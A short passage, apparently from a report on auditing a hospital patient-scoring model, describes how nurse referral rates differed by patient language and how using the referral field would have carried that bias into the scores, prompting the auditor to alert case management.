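Referrals also differed by language. Among patients with similar walking scores, nurses had referred 36% of English speakers but only 24% of patients who needed an interpreter. A model that used the referral would have given the second group lower scores, and so fewer phone calls, because staff had been less likely to notice or record their difficulties. Since language is closely tied to national origin, the hospital also has to consider this gap under Section 1557. Removing the field from the model would not provide case managers to the patients who should have had them, so the auditor also sent the finding to the head of case management.
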